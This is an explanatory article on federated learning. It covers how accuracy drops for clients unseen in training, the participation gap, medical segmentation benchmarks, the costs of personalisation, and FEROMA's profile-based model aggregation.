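# Federated learning on unseen client data: accuracy loss and profile-based aggregation

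## What is federated learning, and when is a client's data unseen?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many owners hold and do not pool. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records, and a central server collects the trained copies and combines them into one. A client can be a phone or a whole organisation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" projects, which can involve up to ten billion phones or sensors, from "cross-silo" projects, which typically join 2 to 100 organisations. Google uses the cross-device form for its mobile keyboard. The cross-silo form suits hospitals that may not share patients' scans.

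A federated model is often deployed at clients that took no part in its training, and its accuracy often falls there. The size of the drop depends on how the new client's data relate to the training data. Papers use "unseen" for at least four different situations, which obscures this relation.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the approach its name and its standard method, Federated Averaging or FedAvg. Suppose several hospitals want a model that detects prostate cancer on MRI scans. Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

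1. The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the prediction error.
3. Each client returns its new weights to the server. The scans stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned weights, and the average is the starting model for the next round.

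Avent and colleagues say that federated learning projects on phones typically use 50 to 5,000 devices per round and run for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The average in step 4 gives more say to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ denotes the weights that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients being averaged. If hospital A has 900 scans and hospital B has 100, and they return 2.0 and 4.0 for the same weight, the server computes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 2.2. It does the same for every other weight in the model, and there may be millions.

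McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. They tested this with two networks, each trained on a different set of 600 handwritten digits. The average was poor when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg ensures a common start by sending every client the same model at the beginning of each round.

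### How clients' data differ

A client's data distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each pair of an input $X$, such as a scan, and its label $Y$, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". If every client had the same distribution, each would in effect hold a random sample of one large dataset. Real clients' distributions usually differ, and such a difference is called a distribution shift.

The joint distribution factors as $P(Y|X)P(X)$ or as $P(X|Y)P(Y)$, and any of these four factors can differ from client to client. The everyday examples below follow Avent and colleagues, and the medical ones mostly follow *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020).

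| What differs | Everyday example | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| $P(X)$: the inputs | People write the same words with a different slant and stroke width | Hospital A has a 1.5-tesla MRI scanner, hospital B a sharper 3-tesla one |
| $P(Y)$: how common each label is | Kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos | Cancer is more common among one hospital's patients |
| $P(Y\mid X)$: the label that a given input gets | Two people type the same opening words and want different next words | Two hospitals grade the same scan by different rules |
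| $P(X\mid Y)$: what a given label looks like | Parked cars wear snow in winter, but only in some regions | The same disease shows itself differently in two patient groups |

Clients also differ in plain quantity of data, which matters for FedAvg because quantity sets the weights of the average.

The rows overlap. A stronger scanner changes how both healthy and diseased prostates look, so $P(X)$ and $P(X|Y)$ change together, and Avent and colleagues expect real datasets to contain a mixture of all these effects. The terms also vary between papers. Avent and colleagues call the last row "concept drift", although it involves no passage of time, and many later papers call both of the last two rows "concept shift".

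Whether one model can serve every client depends on how their data differ. If only $P(X)$ differs, the correct answer for a given scan is the same everywhere, and a single model can in principle learn it. If $P(Y|X)$ differs, the same scan can have different correct answers at different clients, and a single model that sees only the scan must be wrong for some of them. *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues, 2021) proves that when clients' inputs look alike but their labelling rules may differ arbitrarily, other clients' data help a client no more than unlabelled data would. In the worst case, federated training reduces the number of labelled examples a client needs by at most a constant factor, however many others join. Federated methods must therefore assume something about how clients resemble each other, and they differ largely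 in which assumption they make.

The differences described so far are between clients, but a single client's data can also change over time. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) calls this "drift", meaning that $P^{(k)}_{t_1} \neq P^{(k)}_{t_2}$ for the same client $k$ at two times. Hospitals A and B with different scanners are an example of shift. If A replaces its 1.5-tesla scanner with a 3-tesla one in March, A's data drift. Drift during training can destabilise the shared model, and drift afterwards leaves a client with a model that no longer fits its data. The paper also counts the arrival of a new client at test time as drift. It seems clearer to treat that case separately, since a new client has no earlier distribution to drift from.

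The pool of clients can change too. Phones usually qualify for training at night, when they are idle and charging, so which time zones a round's clients come from depends partly on when the round runs.

### Why an average can fail a minority client

Go back to hospitals A and B and the averaged weight of 2.2. Suppose that 2.0 is the value that suits A's scans best, that 4.0 suits B's best, and that the extra error grows with the square of the distance from the best value. A's extra error is then 0.2² = 0.04 and B's is 1.8² = 3.24, or 81 times as much. More training would not help. FedAvg aims to minimise

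$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w),$$

where $F_k$ is the average error on client $k$'s data, and in this example 2.2 is exactly the value that does so. B's patients make up a tenth of the data and get a tenth of the attention. Equal votes would move the weight to 3.0 and give each hospital an extra error of 1.0, so B would gain at A's expense. With only one model to share, the two hospitals can bargain over the loss but cannot get rid of it. Nobody's data have changed and no new client has arrived.

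Clinical data show a similar pattern. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) treats five hospital departments as clients, with the large majority of records coming from the emergency department. The shared model was worst at ranking patients by risk of death in the general medicine department, one of the two smallest, although deaths were more common there than in any other department that could be evaluated. Small size alone does not explain this, because the model did better on a cardiology unit of similar size. The paper interprets the result as underfitting of a small, clinically distinct group. The evidence is weak, since there are only five departments and one had a single death in its test data, but the pattern is what the formula predicts.

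*When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) looks at how the accuracy loss might build up from round to round. Its hardest case is a client whose data contain only one class, in a federation that fine-tunes a large pre-trained model. In some rounds, the worst-off client's accuracy rose during local training, and then averaging undid the gain. The paper's hypothesis is that each averaging step overwrites the minority client's partial progress with changes that suit the majority, so the client starts the next round further from a model that fits its data.

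A model that works well for every participant may still not suit the people it is meant to serve. Xie, Su and Mi (2026), in *Beyond Non-IID*, point out that phone users who opt in to training may come from a narrow demographic, while the model has to serve a broader public. Learning from all available clients can then dilute the information the model needs to serve its intended users.

### Four situations that papers call "unseen"

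Call the range of data distributions that the training clients held the training support. Whether a newcomer falls inside it is roughly the question of whether the model has to interpolate or extrapolate. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, note that these two words have no single agreed meaning, and adopt a definition that is at least exact. An interpolation is any mixture of the training distributions,

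$$p^\lambda = \sum_e \lambda_e\, p^e, \qquad \lambda_e \ge 0, \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1,$$

and extrapolation goes beyond such mixtures. Let the training hospitals be A, with its 1.5-tesla scanner, and B, with its 3-tesla one.

The mildest case is a new client with a familiar distribution, such as a hospital that took no part in training but has a 1.5-tesla scanner and patients like A's. In the formula, A's share is 1 and B's is 0. *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by assuming that every client's data come from one of $M$ distributions, so the only task is to identify which one matches the new client. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) assumes less. In its model, each client has its own distribution, and all clients, old and new, are drawn from one large population of possible clients. A new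 client may then differ from every participant, but the training data come to resemble the population as more clients join. The paper contrasts this with the usual out-of-distribution problem, where the gap between training and test data never closes because data like the test data never enter training.

The next case is a new mixture of familiar distributions. A hospital with both scanners might take 40 per cent of its scans at 1.5 tesla and 60 per cent at 3 tesla. No training hospital had that mixture, but each scan is of a familiar kind, so this still counts as interpolation. A fixed model's error rate on the mixture is the weighted average of its error rates on the two kinds of scan, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the model errs on 5 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second, it errs on 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 per cent of the mixture. Marfoq and colleagues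 treat every client as a mixture of a few underlying distributions and train one component model for each distribution. For a new client they keep these models fixed and fit only the mixing proportions, although that step uses labelled examples, which the client may not have.

Performance can drop even under interpolation, because a client may hold mostly the kind of source data on which the model performs worst. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated a move from medical images of adequate, good or excellent quality to images of adequate quality only. Performance dropped considerably, even though the source data included images of adequate quality.

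The same study also simulated a move to images of insufficient quality, a class entirely missing from the source data. This is the third case, where the distribution lies outside the training support and the model must extrapolate. In the running example, the client would be a hospital whose scanner works at 0.5 tesla. Such a client is unseen in the strict sense because its test data come from a distribution that no training clients held, alone or in combination. A model may still do well on this client, but Castro and colleagues state that there are no guarantees about performance on kinds of variation that the training data lack.

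The border between the second and third cases depends on what is being mixed. Under the mixture definition, a hospital with a 2-tesla scanner lies outside the support, because no blend of 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scans contains a 2-tesla scan. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead interpolate the parameters of the process that generates the data. Field strength would be such a parameter, and 2 tesla lies between A's and B's values. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) draws the line around individual training examples, and by that definition even ordinary generalisation requires extrapolation when the data have many dimensions. A claim that a method "extrapolates" therefore means little unless the reader knows which objects it mixes.

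In the last case, the client took part in training but has no examples of some class. Suppose hospital B's 100 scans include no example of a rare tumour type, while A's include several. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, call such a class locally unseen: client $k$ has $n_c^{(k)} = 0$ examples of class $c$, but other clients have some. Whether this is interpolation depends on the model. A model trained on every client's data has been trained on examples of the tumour, but one that B has tuned to its own scans may no longer recognise it. B's own test data would hardly reveal this, because they contain few such tumours or none. Lin and colleagues tested three methods that fit models to individual clients. As the mix of classes became more uneven between clients, the models' accuracy on clients' own test data rose, while their accuracy across all classes fell.

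A class missing from one client's data poses a different problem from a class missing from every client's data. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) excludes the second case by assuming that each test class is held by at least one client. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) studies that case, using a site that joins after training with unlabelled records that mix known classes with classes no earlier site held. This is again extrapolation, and choosing better among the existing models cannot solve it, because a classifier with $K$ outputs cannot identify a new class until someone adds an output for it.

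## How much accuracy is lost on clients that took no part in training?

The accuracy a model loses between its training data and a new client has two parts. The model usually does better on the examples it trained on than on fresh examples from the same clients, and better on those fresh examples than on data from clients that took no part in training. Yuan and colleagues introduced measuring these two losses separately in federated learning. On their six datasets, average accuracy was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower on new clients than on fresh examples from the training clients. On medical images from new sites, accuracy with FedAvg fell by roughly 2 to 10 points, and a method that came first on three of five sites failed badly on a fourth.

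### Two gaps

Let $F_{\text{train}}$ be a model's average error on the participating clients' training examples, $F_{\text{part}}$ its expected error on fresh data from the same clients, and $F_{\text{new}}$ its expected error over the whole population of possible clients. Then

$$F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{(F_{\text{part}} - F_{\text{train}})}_{\text{out-of-sample gap}} + \underbrace{(F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{part}})}_{\text{participation gap}}.$$

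Suppose a model errs on 4 per cent of the scans it trained on, on 10 per cent of fresh scans from the training hospitals, and on 13 per cent of scans from other hospitals. The total loss of 9 points consists of an out-of-sample gap of 6 and a participation gap of 3. More scans from the same hospitals should shrink the out-of-sample gap, but shrinking the participation gap requires more hospitals or a different method. If all clients' data had the same distribution, the participation gap would be zero, so its size also indicates how much clients differ.

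Measuring both gaps requires holding out both clients and examples. Yuan and colleagues set aside about 20 per cent of the clients, then about 20 per cent of the examples within each remaining client. Earlier studies generally held out only examples, which leaves no new clients to test on, or only clients, which leaves only training examples to compare them with, so the two gaps cannot be separated.

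### Results on six datasets

Of the six tasks, two involve recognising handwritten characters (EMNIST, once with digits only and once with 62 classes), two involve classifying photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and two involve predicting text (the next character in Shakespeare and the next word on Stack Overflow). Yuan and colleagues trained one global model per task, using variants of FedAvg with a more elaborate server step. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

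| Task | Training examples | Fresh examples, same clients | New clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

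On five of the six tasks, most of the accuracy loss already appeared on the clients that took part in training. The additional loss on clients that took no part, called the participation gap, is small but consistent. Federated averaging does not seem to cause it. When Yuan and colleagues pooled the participants' data and trained centrally, the gap on CIFAR-100 was 4.3 points, larger than with federated training. On the two text tasks, the gap grew during training, which suggests that the model was overfitting to the participants.

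Some of these differences are close to what chance could produce. On CIFAR-10, the middle half of the 60 held-out clients had accuracies between 76.7 and 86.0 per cent. If client accuracies are roughly normally distributed, that spread implies a standard error of about 1 point for the 1.7-point gap. But the gap has the same sign in all six tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

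A few clients can also do much worse than the average. On EMNIST digits, a participating client at the 5th percentile had perfect accuracy, while a new client at the 5th percentile had 91.7 per cent. Each client has so few examples that the tail of the distribution is partly noise. For example, a client with 12 test digits gets 91.7 per cent if the model misclassifies one of them.

As Yuan and colleagues added participants, accuracy on new clients rose steadily and the participation gap tended to shrink. Adding clients also adds data, so in another experiment, on EMNIST digits, they held the total number of training examples fixed and varied how many clients supplied them, from 5 per cent of clients with 128 examples each to 80 per cent with 8 each. Spreading the examples across more writers improved accuracy both on new clients and on fresh data from participants.

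### Why splitting data by label hides the gap

Many federated experiments divide an ordinary dataset into artificial clients. Usually, each client gets its own mix of labels, for instance mostly 3s and 7s, and the images for each label are chosen at random. Yuan and colleagues divided EMNIST digits both this way and by actual writer. The artificial clients had more uneven labels than the real ones but a much smaller participation gap.

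The definition of the gap helps to explain this. If $p_c(\xi)$ is the probability of example $\xi$ at client $c$, $\bar p(\xi)$ its probability in the whole population, $f(w,\xi)$ the model's error on it and $K$ the number of participants, then with equal client weights

$$\text{participation gap} = \int f(w,\xi)\left(\bar p(\xi) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(\xi)\right)d\xi .$$

The gap is therefore small once the participants' average distribution resembles the population's. A client with a random selection of 3s and 7s has examples in many people's handwriting, so a modest number of such clients covers nearly every digit and style, while a hundred real writers cover only a hundred styles. Yuan and colleagues estimated the entropy of each client's data, a measure of how varied they are, in nats (units like bits, but based on natural logarithms). The average was about 48 nats for the label-split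 clients and 44 for the real writers, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

Yuan and colleagues instead use a semantic split. A pre-trained network turns each image into a list of features, a clustering step groups similar images within each label, and a matching step joins similar groups from different labels into one client. This split brought the participation gap back on both CIFAR datasets. The two largest gaps in the table, 1.7 and 3.0 points, therefore come from clients constructed to be internally similar. On the four naturally divided tasks, the gap never exceeded 0.9 points.

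### What theory can guarantee

Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, derived upper limits on both gaps from a thought experiment. Candidate clients form $K$ pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which client takes part. Within each chosen client, the examples form $n$ pairs, and another toss for each pair decides which example is used in training. The question is how much an observer could learn about the tosses from the final model and all the candidate data. If the observer can learn nothing about which clients took part, the model can't have fitted those clients better than the ones left out.

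Conditional mutual information, written $I$, measures how much the model $W$ reveals. With $V$ for the tosses between clients, $U$ for the tosses between examples and $\tilde Z$ for all the candidate data, one of the resulting bounds is

$$|F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{train}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;V\mid\tilde Z,U)}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;U\mid\tilde Z,V)}{Kn}},$$

where the left-hand side is an expected value over many training runs. The term with $V$ limits the participation gap and the term with $U$ the out-of-sample gap. Take 100 clients with 600 examples each, and suppose that both information quantities equal 1 nat. The participation term is then about 0.14 and the out-of-sample term about 0.006. Collecting more examples per client would not change the 0.14 at all, while four times as many clients would halve it.

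The rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ that Wang and colleagues state treats the information as constant, but it may grow with the number of clients, $K$. If the model reveals the result of every toss between clients, the information is $K \ln 2$ nats and the participation term is 1.18 for any $K$. The bound then guarantees nothing, because it already assumes errors between 0 and 1.

Differential privacy can keep it small by formally limiting how much any single record can affect the trained model. Wang and colleagues prove that this limit caps both terms, so in this framework privacy also helps the model to generalise. They also derive a faster rate, of order $1/K$, for models whose training error is close to zero.

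These results also assume that every client has the same number of examples and that, as in Yuan and colleagues' model, all clients come independently from one population. The bound therefore covers the average new client from that population, but not a hospital outside it.

In FedAvg experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, estimates of the bounds stayed below 1 and close to the measured total gap. However, Wang and colleagues sorted the images by label and gave each client two blocks. Splits by label tend to hide the participation gap, so these experiments are probably a better test of the out-of-sample term than of the participation gap. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to more than two levels of sampling, such as regions, hospitals and patients. Its bound sums, across levels, how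 much the distribution of trained models changes once one knows which candidates were chosen.

In *Advocating for the Silent*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had earlier objected that two-level analyses ignore the properties of clients' distributions and offer no way to improve results for clients that take no part in training. They reasoned that examples that are rare in training may be common elsewhere, and proposed weighting each example's error by $\log(1/P(z))$, where $P(z)$ is the example's probability at a training client. A kind of image that makes up 50 per cent of a client's data normally counts 50 times as much as one that makes up 1 per cent, but under this weighting it counts about 7.5 times as much. An image that no training client could produce has probability zero and contributes nothing to the measure, so the method prepares a model only for different proportions of the kinds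 of image that training clients can produce.

### Measurements at new medical sites

*FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 federated methods on nine medical segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ, vessel or tumour in an image. In most tasks, each client is a separate hospital or public dataset. For four of the tasks, the study also tested seven methods on datasets absent from training, with no further tuning.

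The score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the set of pixels $A$ that the model marks with the set $B$ that an expert marked:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

If the expert marked 100 pixels and the model marked 80, with 60 in common, the Dice score is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 67 per cent. Correctly unmarked background does not count, so Dice is stricter than the share of correct pixels. A model that marks nothing in a mostly empty image would be right about most pixels but have a Dice score of zero.

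The table compares each new dataset with the clients that took part in the same task. FedLWS is a variant of FedAvg that shrinks the averaged weights by a different factor in each layer. The participants' figures are plain averages over clients, and for FedAvg the brackets give the lowest and highest client values.

| New dataset | Task | FedAvg, participants | FedAvg, new | FedLWS, participants | FedLWS, new |
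|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Retinal vessels | 73.0 (68.5–78.1) | 63.4 | 75.3 | 66.4 |
| IOSTAR | Retinal vessels | 73.0 (68.5–78.1) | 64.0 | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| MSD | Prostate on MRI | 84.1 (76.4–89.0) | 82.2 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Kvasir-SEG | Polyps in endoscopy | 74.4 (49.7–90.0) | 72.1 | 73.6 | 20.7 |
| BUS | Breast tumours on ultrasound | 80.6 (71.9–90.6) | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.2 |

With FedAvg, the model scored lower on the two unseen retinal datasets than on any participating client. Its scores on the other three unseen datasets fell within the participants' range. It did far better on Kvasir-SEG, which it had never trained on, than on the worst polyp client that took part in training, so participation does not guarantee a client better results than one that stayed out.

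FedLWS had the highest score of the seven methods on ARIA, IOSTAR and MSD. On Kvasir-SEG it scored only 20.69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.68 over three runs. The other six methods scored between 71 and 75 there, so the images themselves were evidently not too hard. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FedLWS had adapted too closely to the features of the training clients, but they report no experiment that tests this. They also conclude that methods which do well across participants tend to do well on new sites. Kvasir-SEG is an exception, because FedLWS's average on the participating polyp clients was within a point of FedAvg's and gave no sign of the failure.

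The tests on new sites covered only methods that produce a single shared model. Personalised methods, which give each client its own model, often did better for clients that took part in training. On retinal vessels, for example, FedBN averaged 75.7 against FedAvg's 73.0. FedBN keeps each client's normalisation layers private, so a new site would have to obtain its own layers before it could use the method.

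### What personalisation costs

Personalisation lowers participants' accuracy on classes missing from their own data. Lin and colleagues measure this loss by scoring each client's model in four ways. Local accuracy uses the client's own test data, which has that client's mix of classes. Global accuracy uses a shared test set that gives every class equal weight. Rare accuracy covers the two classes with the fewest training examples at that client, and unseen accuracy covers the classes with none.

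So "unseen" here means locally unseen, like hospital B's rare tumour type, and none of the clients is new. The following percentages are for FedRS, a collection of satellite and aerial images with 15 classes and 135 clients, 10 of which train in each round. FedGRC is Lin and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Local | Global | Unseen | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 59.97 | 61.27 | 59.15 | 64.32 |
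| FedRep | 71.30 | 25.19 | 0.00 | 18.93 |
| FedROD | 71.62 | 62.26 | 63.13 | 62.61 |
| FedGRC | 89.11 | 87.08 | 87.34 | 87.54 |

FedRep gains 11 points over FedAvg on local data and gets every test image of a locally missing class wrong. It had the same score of zero in all four of the CIFAR settings that Lin and colleagues tested. The likely cause is its design. FedRep shares the part of the network that extracts features, but each client trains and keeps its own head, the final part that turns features into a score for each class. With the usual training loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the score $s_c$ of class $c$ is

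$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[y = c],$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, and $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 if $c$ is the correct label and 0 otherwise. If a client has no examples of class $c$, the slope is always positive, and every training step pushes that class's score down. In FedAvg the same happens during local training, but the server then averages the head with those of clients that do have the class. FedRep's heads never go to the server, so nothing reverses the push.

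FedROD's result supports this explanation. It keeps a shared head and adds a personal one, and it matches FedRep's local accuracy while scoring 63.13 on locally missing classes. pFedGM's results also point to the head. pFedGM adapts only its classifier during personalisation, and its local accuracy rose from 57.75 to 67.34 while its accuracy on unseen classes fell from 52.51 to 10.09.

If a client's future data have the same classes as its training data, FedRep's zero accuracy on missing classes does not matter, and FedRep gives the client higher accuracy than FedAvg. If a share $q$ of its future cases comes from classes it lacked in training and the rest keep the local mix, accuracy is about $71.30(1-q)$ for FedRep and $59.97(1-q) + 59.15q$ for FedAvg, so FedAvg is more accurate once $q$ exceeds roughly 16 per cent.

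FedGRC tries to avoid the choice by letting the amount of local data decide how far to personalise. It represents each class by an average feature vector, and computes client $k$'s version as

$$\tilde\mu_c^{(k)} = \mu_c + \frac{n_c^{(k)}}{n_c^{(k)} + m_0}\left(\mu_c^{(k)} - \mu_c\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average over all clients, $\mu_c^{(k)}$ the client's own average, $n_c^{(k)}$ its number of examples of the class, and $m_0$ a constant. If $m_0$ were 10, a client with no examples would keep the shared average, one with 10 would move halfway to its own, and one with 90 would move nine tenths of the way. The caution is necessary. When Lin and colleagues let clients use their own averages outright on CIFAR-100, accuracy on rare classes fell from 57.83 to 1.17 per cent.

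This step added 1.4 points of local accuracy and 0.5 points on unseen classes. Most of FedGRC's large lead in the table was there before its own components were added: a shared model trained on two altered copies of each image already reached 78.09 and 76.45 per cent on these two measures. When Lin and colleagues made the labels on CIFAR-10 extremely uneven, FedGRC had lower local accuracy than BTFL, a method that combines shared and personal predictions at test time (73.81 against 89.45 per cent). FedGRC did much better on locally missing classes, with 73.88 per cent against 7.45 for BTFL.

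### Too few clients, or a different distribution?

A fixed model has the same expected error on any two clients with the same data distribution, whether or not they took part in training. New clients do worse because training fits the model to the particular clients it had. The loss arises either because there were too few training clients, a sampling problem that more clients should fix, or because the new client lies outside the training support.

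Yuan and colleagues' held-out clients are a random part of the same pool, so their experiments almost necessarily concern the sampling problem. The medical results could reflect that problem or a real difference between the new datasets and the old ones. Six datasets took part in the retinal task, and FedAvg lost 9.6 points on ARIA. Another 20 retinal datasets might have covered images like ARIA's, or ARIA might differ from all of them in some way that matters. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the number of clients or measure how much the new datasets differed from the old ones.

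ARIA may also be a harder dataset. For each participating client, the benchmark includes the score of a model trained on that client's data alone. On the worst polyp client, this local model scored 71.6 per cent and FedAvg scored 49.7, so the images were manageable and the shared model was a poor fit. That client, which has only 196 images, lost 22 points even though it took part in training. ARIA and the other new datasets have no such local model, so the effects of difficulty and distribution shift are mixed in their scores. Separating them requires an experiment that controls the shift, for example by leaving one known domain out of training or by varying the unseen rate among the test clients.

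## How does profile-based aggregation choose models?

Profile-based aggregation gives a new client the model of the training client whose profile is nearest to its own. A profile is a short list of statistics describing a client's data. During training, clients with similar profiles share more of their models' weights. The method compares profiles because a new client often has no labels with which to test which model fits best. With a single shared model, every new client would get the same weights, however unusual its data are.

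The main example is FEROMA, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It builds on FLUX, an earlier client-clustering method from largely the same group. Both methods rank the available models by similarity, but neither checks whether the most similar one is similar enough. An unseen client therefore gets a model the same way a familiar one does, with no warning.

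### Four steps from data to profile

A useful profile is short, lies close to the profiles of similar datasets, and has a part that a client can compute without labels. FEROMA summarises latent vectors rather than raw pixels. A latent vector is the set of numbers that a network's last hidden layer produces for an input, which the network then turns into class scores. Profiles are comparable only if all clients compute these vectors with the same network, so FEROMA needs a few rounds of ordinary training first. In the experiments, which last 20 rounds, profile weighting starts in round 6.

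Li and colleagues build the profile in four steps:

1. Each client finds the smallest and largest value of every latent coordinate in its data and sends them to the server. The server takes the overall minimum and maximum of each coordinate and sends these common bounds back.
2. Every client draws the same 200 random points, spread uniformly within the bounds, from a shared random seed. It fits a principal component analysis (PCA) to them, which finds the directions in which points vary most, and keeps the first ten. Since the points are identical, all clients end up with the same projection.
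3. Each client projects its own latent vectors to ten numbers per example. It computes the mean and variance of each of the ten, once over all its examples and once for each class. It does this on three random subsets of about half its data and averages the results.
4. The client adds a small amount of random noise to every statistic and sends the profile to the server.

With ten means and ten variances for the whole dataset and for each of $U$ classes, the profile has

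$$d = (10 + 10)(1 + U)$$

entries. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes, that makes 220 numbers. The network for this task has 62,006 parameters, so the profile adds about 0.35 per cent to what a client uploads. For CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, the profile has 2,020 numbers and the model 6.8 million.

The noise limits what a profile reveals about any single record. It also stops a client whose data never change from matching its own previous profile exactly in every round. Such a match would give the client's own old model the largest weight each time, at the expense of equally relevant models from other clients.

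Step 2 can remove a difference between clients from the profile if that difference lies mostly in the directions PCA discards. PCA normally looks for directions in which real data vary, but here it is applied only to points scattered evenly in a box. The coordinates of such points are independent, and a coordinate whose range has width $r$ has variance $r^2/12$. With enough points, PCA would therefore pick the ten latent coordinates with the widest ranges, whether or not clients differ in them. With only 200 points, random variation in the sample shifts the directions somewhat.

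The profile also has no entry for how common each class is. Differences in $P(Y)$ still affect it indirectly, because the overall mean is the average of the class means weighted by class frequency. The per-class entries are noisier than the overall ones because each is computed only from that class's examples. For instance, a client with 300 examples in ten equally common classes has about 30 per class.

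### What does the distance between two profiles measure?

The intended yardstick is the 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. For two clients whose projected latent vectors have means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, Li and colleagues define the profile distance $\Delta$ by

$$\Delta^2 = \lVert\mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \lVert\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2\rVert_F^2$$

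(the second term adds up the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices) and prove that

$$c_-\,\Delta \le W_2 \le c_+\,\Delta, \qquad c_- = \min\left\{1, \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}}\right\}, \quad c_+ = \max\left\{1, \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\right\}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest variances that the data may have in any direction.

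This link is looser than it may look. For example, in one dimension, two clients with equal means and variances of 1 and 4 have a Wasserstein distance of 2 − 1 = 1, the difference between their standard deviations, but a profile distance of 4 − 1 = 3, the difference between their variances. The theorem allows anything from 0.75 to 3.

The proof assumes that the latent vectors follow a normal distribution, that $\lambda_{\min}$ is above zero, and that the clients' covariance matrices share the same axes. All three assumptions are open to doubt:

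- A client with half its values at −1 and half at +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, exactly like a client with a bell curve around 0. The profile cannot tell them apart. A hospital with two kinds of scanner might well produce two such peaks.
- Li and colleagues argue that the common bounds from step 1 keep the variances in range. The bounds do cap the largest variance, but nothing stops the smallest from approaching zero. A variance of 0.0001 already gives $c_+ = 50$.
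- Since PCA never sees the clients' data, there is no particular reason why their covariance matrices should be diagonal along the axes it picks. The proof uses whole matrices, but the profile contains only the variances. Two clients with the same means and variances but opposite correlations get identical profiles.

The measurements are more informative than the theorem. Li and colleagues compared profile distances with two established distances for 44,850 pairs of MNIST profiles. The gap to the Wasserstein distance averaged 0.49 and never exceeded 1.06. The gap to the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged 0.32, which is large for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. A gap that was the same for every pair would do no harm, since FEROMA only uses which profiles are closer than others. But the clients in this test differed in $P(Y|X)$, with the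 same kinds of image and different labels. The test therefore provides little evidence about the label-free part of the profile, which a new client has to rely on.

### From distances to an averaged model

FedAvg computes one average per round and sends it to everyone. In FEROMA, the server computes a separate average for each client. It measures the distance $D_j$ from the receiving client's current profile to the profile that each client $j$ had in the previous round, and turns these distances into weights that add up to 1:

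$$w_j = \frac{e^{-D_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-D_{j'}}}.$$

This formula is known as a softmax. An optional threshold $\tau$ then sets every weight below $\tau$ to zero, and the server rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. With $\bar w_j$ for the final weights and $\theta_j$ for the model that client $j$ trained in the previous round, the receiving client starts from

$$\theta = \sum_j \bar w_j\, \theta_j$$

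and trains this model on its own data as usual.

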